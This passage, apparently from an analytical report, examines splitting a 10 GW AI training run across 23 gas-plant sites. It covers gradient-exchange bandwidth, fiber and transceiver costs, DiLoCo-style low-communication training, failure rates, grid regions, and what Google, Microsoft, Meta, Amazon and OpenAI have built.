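Sending the gradients takes longer. Each site passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbors in both directions. They add their own numbers and pass on the sums, until every site has the complete total. Each link has to carry about one full gradient in each direction per update. At 16 bits per parameter, that takes

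72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 ms.

Including latency, the exchange takes about 215 ms, or 4.5% of the time per update. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would take 4.5 days longer. The real delay should be shorter, because a site can start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while it is still calculating the rest.

A link of six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it would need only about 120 pairs of fibers, which would fit in one standard 288-strand cable. The racks at the smallest site have ports for about 44 petabits per second in total, and the links to its two neighbors would use 12 of that.

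Buying and burying the fiber would cost about $290 million, mostly for the digging, and the switches about $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion that Epoch AI allows for the buildings and racks.

The estimate leaves out at least one large item, the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each. If a long-distance transceiver cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, over eight times the estimate for the rest of the network. Even then, the network would add less than 2% to the cost of the buildings and racks.

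### Batch size, failures and uneven sites

The batch size is the least certain number in the design. Epoch AI bases it on research showing that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, and extrapolates well beyond any published run. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million tokens, one seventeenth of the design's batch size. Scaling DeepSeek's batch size by the same square-root rule gives about 730 million tokens.

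The table shows the effect of smaller batches if the chips can't compute during the exchange.

| Batch size | Time per update | Slowdown at 6 petabits per second | Bandwidth needed to limit the slowdown to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens (Epoch AI) | 4.8 s | 4.5% | 5.4 petabits per second |
| 730 million (scaled from DeepSeek-V3) | 3.2 s | 7% | 8.6 petabits per second |
| 250 million | 1.1 s | 20% | 38 petabits per second |
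| 63 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.27 s | 79% | No bandwidth is enough |

With batches below about 110 million tokens, fiber latency alone would take up more than 5% of the run. Batches that small would probably leave GPUs underused even at a single campus, since a batch of 63 million tokens would give each of the run's 3.7 million GPUs only 17 tokens per update.

The bandwidth needed also depends on the model's design. The amount of data in each exchange scales with the total of 72 trillion parameters, while the computation scales with only the 4 trillion active for a given token. A model with 4 trillion parameters, all active, would need the same training compute but one eighteenth of the bandwidth.

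Data parallelism looks much worse on rented connections. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites an analytical model in which data-parallel training slows sharply when the chips are in different cloud regions. It also cites measurements across several continents in which data-transfer fees could exceed the cost of the computers. Epoch AI's result therefore depends on the developer having its own fiber.

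Failures are a serious problem for any synchronized run of this size. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. Even if the run can continue without the faulty chips, the cluster does useful work only 58% of the time, falling to 40% with 2.4 million chips. The failure rate is deliberately harsh, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting delays. But the 10 GW design has more chips still, and it would face the same problem even on a single campus.

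Long distances add the risk of a broken link. Epoch AI expects ordinary transmission errors to cause at most about one repeated packet per exchange, which adds only around a millisecond. A cut cable is more serious, but sites linked in a ring stay connected after one cut, so the run could in principle continue.

The sites also differ in size, so the largest, at the Rock Springs plant, would process about 85 million tokens of each batch and the smallest about 34 million. All the sites finish together as long as the software divides the batch according to each site's current speed. If one slows down, the others wait for it until the software divides the work again.

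This could happen often, because these gas plants normally run when local demand peaks. The spare capacities of the 23 plants total almost exactly 10 GW, so there is no reserve to replace a site that has to cut back. If Rock Springs dropped out for an afternoon and the others took over its work, each update would take about 8% longer. A heat wave across the eastern states would be worse, since it could affect many sites at once.

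### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which lets each site train alone for a while before it communicates. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps, *H*, on its own part of the data.
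3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The result shows how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared weights.

The update in the fourth step usually has momentum, so it also continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. The sites then start again from the new shared weights. Since they communicate once every *H* steps, they send about *H* times less data.

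If the sites in Epoch AI's ring exchanged updates every 30 steps, they would have 143 seconds between exchanges instead of 4.8. Completing each exchange in 5% of that time would require about 160 terabits per second, less than the capacity of the MAREA cable. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce the requirement to about 50 terabits per second.

DiLoCo's drawback is that it isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and their average may be worse than one model trained on all the data.

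Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss, a measure of prediction error, was than in ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Loss with ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
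|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models get larger. The trend is clear up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that the gap with four copies stays at about 0.3%, possibly because the researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them directly.

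Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. By the paper's scaling law for ordinary training, a 0.3% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute, and a 1.1% higher loss to losing about a fifth. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger penalty, with going from one copy to eight having the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. Its baseline is a single-copy version of DiLoCo, which does slightly better than ordinary training because of the extra momentum step. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 23 copies would need about 1.8 times as much compute. The penalty might be smaller for a frontier model, but these experiments end at 10 billion parameters.

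Infrequent exchanges also save less bandwidth than the number of steps between them suggests. When Charles and colleagues simulated training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 687 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo with exchanges every 100 steps needed 72, about a tenth as much. It sends far less data in total, but in bursts while the chips are idle.

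### Newer versions of DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, from January 2025, avoids bursts of traffic between sites. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges different fragments at different times while the chips keep computing. Epoch AI estimates that this method, with updates compressed to 4 bits per number, reduces bandwidth about 100-fold. But the sites still have to advance together, so a failure at one can stop them all.

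Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets each group of chips train at its own pace. A coordinating program collects a fragment of the model from each group that is ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged version. It skips a group that has failed and brings it up to date when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for a system that can't continue without its faulty chips.

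The method also helps when sites run at different speeds. In a test with two generations of Google's TPU chips, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. Waiting for all eight groups reduced useful work to 84%. Merging as soon as one group was ready kept every chip busy, but the model's average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period for the slower groups kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0.

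The next table compares average benchmark scores after ordinary training and after Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups, with no simulated failures.

| Model | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled | Vision, ordinary | Vision, Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
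| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

The text scores are about equal. The vision scores are up to two points lower with Decoupled DiLoCo in the three shorter runs, but the gap disappears in the two longer runs. This is encouraging, because frontier models train on far more text. However, the largest run in the table used only about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, around 30,000 times less than GPT-6 Astra.

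For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, with one second of computation per step, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with 4-bit compression. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit compression raised the loss by 0.09%, and 2-bit compression raised it by 32%.

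If the required bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design would need less than 3 terabits per second between sites. A single pair of fibers could carry that, so a developer could rent existing fiber instead of burying 4,800 km of its own. Nobody has shown that the method still works for a model thousands of times larger than those Google tested.

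The largest known run that used infrequent exchanges took place over the public internet. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone could join, and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants for the computing they contributed. Up to 20 took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections of no more than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time. To keep the exchanges short, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds.

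The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained in ordinary data centers on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data and methods differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and a well-trained model of the same size would probably score much higher by 2026. Still, the run shows that infrequent, heavily compressed updates can train a usable model of 72 billion parameters.

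Two other papers address problems that would matter more at larger scale. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each copy of the model exchanges updates with only one or two others at a time. With eight copies of a 551-million-parameter model, the two-partner version could match the reference run. *DistP* (2026) proposes rules for transferring learning rates and other settings from a small run to a large one. A developer would need such rules because it can't afford to repeat a frontier run to find the best settings.

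### What developers have done so far

Google has split frontier runs across data centers since at least 2023. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that the company trained Gemini Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google gave each group of 4,096 chips a copy of the model and used data parallelism between the groups, which synchronized at every step. Kurian did not say how many sites there were. The sites were probably in the same metropolitan area, since EPRI wrote in 2025 that developers had demonstrated synchronized training over 15 to 50 miles.

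Gemini Ultra took 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4 over about the same number of days, so it would have needed around 50 MW on equally efficient chips. Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI thinks that training run occupied two to four nearby buildings and drew 20 to 200 MW, with a central estimate of 40 MW.

Nvidia tested a much longer distance in May 2025 when, according to Epoch AI, it used data parallelism to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Latency at that distance is only about 5 ms each way. The test almost certainly used far less than a gigawatt, since the largest training runs of the time needed about 150 MW. The model was also about 200 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's design, so each exchange involved much less data.

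Microsoft has built the largest network meant for splitting one training run across distant sites. It connects the company's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire, over dedicated fiber. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the largest models now need more than one or two data centers. He says nobody else has had to solve this problem because nobody else has reached Microsoft's scale. According to the article, Microsoft built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power.

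The Atlanta and Wisconsin sites together have about a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's estimate of Atlanta's training speed implies around 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 420 MW of IT power. Adding about 370 MW for Wisconsin and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 950 MW.

It is much less clear that Microsoft has used both sites for a single pretraining run. One of its managers describes the network as supporting "one complex job", but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that assigns different kinds of work, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, to different sites. Neither account names a model that Microsoft trained across both sites or gives the bandwidth between them.

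The amount of fiber Microsoft has added suggests that its connection between Wisconsin and Atlanta is far smaller than the links in the 10 GW design. Microsoft added 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year. If it counts each strand separately, as is common in the industry, that is less than the 168,000 strand miles needed for a single link of 6 petabits per second between the two sites. A smaller model or less frequent exchanges would require much less fiber.

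Google's real-world test of Decoupled DiLoCo covered long distances but used little power. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth, but it also shows that the training was about as fast as it would be with all the groups in one data center.

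The table compares these projects with a 1 GW run. The power figures are rough estimates, mostly from chip counts and typical overheads.

| Project | Distance | Exchange | Power | Share of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Probably one metropolitan area | Every step | About 50 MW | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Nearby buildings | Every step | 20 to 200 MW | 2 to 20% |
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | 1,000 km | Every step | Probably under 150 MW | Under 15% |
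| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Public internet | Every 30 steps | About 0.4 MW | 0.04% |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter test, 2026 | Across the United States | One fragment at a time | Around 1 MW | 0.1% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta | 700 miles | Not disclosed | About 950 MW of capacity | 95%, if one run used both sites |

The published evidence covers either large runs over short distances or small runs over long ones. Developers may have gone further in private. SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to expand their training to multiple campuses.

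### Work that needs much less communication

Epoch AI chose a run of pure pretraining because it is the hardest case for the network. It expects much of the compute in an actual 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and to synthetic data, which is text generated by one model to train another. Both are easier to spread across distant sites than pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at problems need only a recent copy of the weights. They send back text and don't have to exchange gradients. They can keep working with slightly outdated weights, often two to five updates old, while a new version arrives.

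Sending all 72 trillion weights to a site once an hour, at 16 bits each, would take 320 gigabits per second, nearly 20,000 times less bandwidth than the links in the ring. The text sent back would take even less, about 7 gigabits per second in total at 32 bits per token, if the sites produced tokens as fast as the pretraining run reads them.

In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning over the internet to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines contributing. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. This was partly because the software discarded sets of attempts that the model could not learn from.

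If a run split its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Grok 4 did, and used four fifths of the reinforcement learning compute to generate attempts, 40% of the total could run at distant sites with ordinary long-distance connections. The chips that update the weights would still need to be on one campus or use one of the methods for splitting pretraining. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

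Generating synthetic data requires even less coordination, because the model that produces the text doesn't change during the process. Each site needs one copy of the weights at the start and can send back its output whenever a connection is free. A site can stop for several hours when the local grid is short of power, and the others can carry on.

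## What splitting a run does to its power requirement

Splitting a training run across several sites reduces how much power each site has to supply but hardly changes the total. The run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP needs about 10 GW for 100 days on a single campus. Across 23 campuses it still needs about 10 GW, all at once, because the sites train in step.

### One site, four or 23

The table compares Epoch AI's 23-site design with the same run on one campus and on four equal campuses. The four-site column assumes the same 4,800 km ring and 6-petabit-per-second links.

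| | One site | Four sites | 23 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power per site | 10 GW | 2.5 GW | 0.31 to 0.78 GW, average 0.44 GW |
| Utilities | One | One to four | Roughly a dozen, in nine states |
| Longest delay from exchanging gradients | None | 3.5 days | 4.5 days |
| Extra power to finish in 100 days anyway | None | Up to 0.4 GW | Up to 0.5 GW |

Going from four sites to 23 adds little delay. In a ring of *n* sites, each link carries (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* of the gradient per update, which is 75% with four sites and 96% with 23. The network equipment would draw only 21 MW, or 0.2% of the total, even at 30 watts for each of the 345,000 transceivers and 2 kilowatts for each of about 5,500 switches.

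The total rises much more if the developer saves on fiber by exchanging updates less often. Using Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for that method, the same run would need about 13 GW across four sites or 18 GW across 23. Other experiments found a penalty of only about 6% with four copies of the model, but even that would add 0.6 GW to a 10 GW run, at a cost of about $17 billion ($29 billion per gigawatt). The whole fiber network would cost about $4 billion, so a developer at this scale should buy the fiber unless it can't get permission to lay it.

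Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028, is the only campus on Epoch AI's November list due to be large enough for the four-way split. The sites in the 23-way split are an ordinary size. The average one needs the same power as Fairwater Wisconsin's first building, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts at 369 MW of IT power, or about 0.44 GW with cooling.

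### How far apart the sites have to be

EPRI points out that the distance between sites determines which bottleneck a developer avoids. Two campuses 15 to 50 miles apart have separate land and substations, but they may well buy power from the same utility, over some of the same transmission lines. Splitting a run between them helps if the limit is the connection to one campus, but not if the region is short of power plants.

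Sites in different grid regions avoid that limit too. Fairwater Wisconsin is in the grid operator MISO's territory and its sister site near Atlanta is outside it, so a delayed power line in Wisconsin doesn't hold up the Georgia campus.

Sites in different states can be in the same grid region. Amazon's Project Rainier has sites in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, but the Indiana and Pennsylvania sites are both in the region of PJM, a grid operator whose territory stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. Judging by their coordinates, 16 of the 23 plants in Epoch AI's design are also in PJM, and they account for 7.1 of the 10 GW. The design therefore reduces the load on individual grid connections much more than it spreads the load among regions.

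All 23 plants are also on the eastern grid, which runs at a single frequency. If the servers' power swung by half at each training step, a 10 GW run would swing by about 3.1 GW. Each of the 23 sites would contribute only about 135 MW, which is easier on the local lines, but the grid's frequency responds to the total. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a passage by Choukse and colleagues that already describes single jobs filling several data centers on the same grid. To divide the swing between grids, a developer would have to put some of the sites in Texas or the West.

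### How Epoch AI chose the plants

Epoch AI began with the US Energy Information Administration's list of generators for 2024 and kept natural gas plants with more than 300 MW of capacity. Emissions records from the Environmental Protection Agency show how much electricity each plant generated that year. Dividing this by what the plant could have generated at full power gives its utilization, and

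spare power = capacity × (1 − utilization).

The 23 chosen plants each have between 307 MW and 779 MW to spare, with the most at Rock Springs. Some are close together, such as the pair in Sayreville and two plants near Monroe, Georgia, that are about 300 meters apart. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, the 23 plants count as 21 sites.

Epoch AI considers it unlikely that these particular plants would be ready to provide so much capacity, and uses them as a proxy for the power available nearby. This caution is justified because an annual average doesn't show when a plant runs. A plant that ran at full power for six months and stood idle for six would count as having half its capacity to spare, despite having none to spare while running. Rock Springs, at 2% utilization, would also burn about 50 times as much gas if it ran at full power all year, and its pipeline and air permit would have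 to allow that.

The list is good evidence that many places have a few hundred megawatts of generation idle for most of the year, but much weaker evidence that one developer could contract for 10 GW of it by 2030. EPRI considers it unclear whether runs of that size will be feasible by then, even if developers split them.

### What a developer gains by splitting

Many more places can supply 440 MW than 10 GW, and utilities prefer smaller customers, but smaller sites don't automatically get faster connections. The waits of more than 55 months apply to requests above 200 MW, and every site in the 23-way design exceeds that. Keeping each request below 200 MW would take at least 50 sites.

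A developer that splits a run across sites can request power for all of them in parallel, and a refusal then affects only one site. When New Mexico rejected the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, the decision held up power for the entire 2.45 GW campus. Losing an average site from the 23-site design would remove about 4% of the run's power.

A network of sites is also easier to enlarge than a single campus, which can grow only until it runs out of land or transmission capacity. A developer can keep linking new sites to the network, including data centers it built for other purposes.

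### What it gives up

Each additional site needs its own permits, and the fiber needs permission along its whole route. Epoch AI expects the permits for interstate construction to be a bigger problem than the cost of the cable. The developer must also find skilled workers and materials in every location. Building costs range from $9.3 million per megawatt of IT capacity in San Antonio to $15 million in Reno. If building in 23 places raised the average building cost by 10%, the extra $9 billion would be more than twice the cost of the network.

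More sites also mean more failures. Suppose each site is down for three days of a 100-day run, at random. A run that stops whenever any site is down would work 97% of the time with one site, 89% with four and 50% with 23. If the other sites can carry on, the run loses about 3% of its computation in every case. Whether the software can continue without a site therefore matters far more than the number of sites.

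Three days is not an extreme assumption, given the outages at OpenAI's Abilene campus. Microsoft expects much better at its Atlanta site, where it counts on the grid to be available 99.99% of the time, or less than an hour of downtime a year. It left out on-site generation and backup batteries for the GPUs there, which saved money and construction time.

The hardest risk to estimate is a change in training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a future method that needs constant communication between all the chips might work only on one campus. The current trend favors splitting because reinforcement learning and synthetic data need little communication. But a developer that commits $240 billion to scattered buildings and racks is betting that this trend will last as long as the chips are useful.

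### What developers have done

Epoch AI expects developers to secure single sites with as much power as they can get and to split runs only when they have to. For runs above 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. In November 2025, Epoch AI added that its best guess was that training at one site would remain the norm for two more years.

That guess rested partly on Fairwater Wisconsin, which was supposed to have twice the 2.5 million H100-equivalents that the largest run would need by late 2027. The campus is behind schedule, and Epoch AI now expects it to have only 889,000 until May 2028, when nine more buildings should bring it to 4.5 million. But the largest runs are behind schedule too. GPT-6 Astra used about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which any of several campuses could supply by itself.

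Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant sites. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the Atlanta site has had 636 MW of IT power since June 2026, when two more buildings started up. Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 GW of facility power, which is more than the 950 MW implied by older figures but still less than Colossus 2 has on one campus. Microsoft is also enlarging its biggest site, as Epoch AI predicted. Wisconsin should have 78% of the pair's power in 2028, so adding Atlanta to a run there would increase the run's power by only 28%.

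Microsoft pretrained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 GPUs in "one logical cluster at one site", according to the technical report that Lockwood quotes in *MAI-1*. The run needed only about 22 MW, so Microsoft had no reason to split it across sites.

**Google** fits the prediction least well. According to EPRI, Jeff Dean, a Gemini leader, said the company trained Gemini 1.5 across several metropolitan areas, though the distances are unclear. The largest runs of that time needed tens of megawatts, which one campus could have supplied. Google probably split the work because its chips were already spread over many data centers. In *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, Koley and Singh (2026) now present splitting work across campuses as a strategy. They argue that moving data is much easier than moving electricity, so Google builds campuses where it can get power and pools them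 over its network. They don't name a model trained this way.

Amazon has spread Project Rainier over three states, but neither Albergotti nor Amazon describes a single run that crosses state lines. Amazon is also nearly doubling its largest campus, New Carlisle. One utility, Indiana Michigan Power, serves the site, which DataCenterNews expects to draw 2.2 GW. Anthropic has an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, over twice New Carlisle's expected draw, so most of that capacity must go elsewhere. The agreement covers serving users as well as training, and does not specify the size of one run.

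OpenAI planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the additional capacity at other locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. Another Stargate campus, planned at 2 GW, is just across the county line and will have its own gas plant, so the two sites don't have to compete for a grid connection. Together with the original 1.2 GW at Abilene and Microsoft's expansion, it should bring the area to about 4 GW by the end of 2028. That matches the low end of EPRI's forecast for a single training run in 2030, although the chips will have different owners and nobody has announced a plan to link them.

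OpenAI's published engineering work concentrates on large single clusters. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol that OpenAI uses at both Abilene and Fairwater to route around broken links within microseconds. The design needs only two layers of switches to connect about 131,000 GPUs, which would require 330 to 380 MW of facility power. The article doesn't mention runs that span both campuses.

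Meta's largest cluster, Prometheus, will spread a gigawatt over several buildings in one region, according to the company's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Meta's network design allows 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. That is three to eight times the bandwidth of the links in Epoch AI's design, so Epoch AI's bandwidth requirement no longer looks unusual. If all the chips in a building sent data out at once, each would get less than a quarter of its usual bandwidth, so Meta must keep the heaviest traffic inside each building.

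Epoch AI was right that developers would keep enlarging their main campuses, and none of the five has named a frontier model that it trained across distant sites in 2026. But Epoch AI was probably wrong to treat splitting a run as a last resort. Google split runs long before it had to, and Microsoft and Meta are building networks for doing so while their largest campuses still have room to grow.

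### How much has to be tightly connected

The comparison of one, four and 23 sites treats all 10 GW as synchronized pretraining. In reinforcement learning, only the chips that update the weights need fast links to one another. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1, a model built on MAI-Base-1, used 4,096 GPUs to generate attempts and 768 to update the weights, according to Lockwood. The GPUs updating the weights made up 16% of the total, close to the one fifth in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. Both jobs were tiny by frontier standards, but if the ratio held at 10 GW, 1.6 GW would need fast links and the other 8.4 GW could go wherever there was power.

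Pretraining would then determine how large the main campus has to be. Suppose the run's 24,000 GWh divide equally between the two phases, and the developer stretches out pretraining:

| Phase | Length | Total power | Tightly connected power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 days | 2.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 days | 10 GW | 1.6 GW |

The whole run takes 250 days, just inside Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. Fairwater Wisconsin could host all the tightly connected work in 2028 if Microsoft devoted nearly the whole campus to the run. The newsletter Data Center Richness predicts a similar split, in which scattered sites supplement the giant clusters rather than replace them.

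A forecaster could correctly say this run needs 10 GW, since that is its peak demand and determines how many chips the developer must have. The developer would look for a 2.5 GW campus, and the utilities at the other sites might each supply a few hundred megawatts for seven weeks. EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW for 2030 refers to the total, so it could be right even if no single utility receives a request that large.

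The scattered part can also tolerate interruptions. Its chips do much the same work as chips that serve users, so a developer could switch them between the two jobs, as Anthropic has done with some of Rainier's chips. If a developer did this during a frontier run, the run's power draw would change from hour to hour, and a single figure in gigawatts would describe only its peak.
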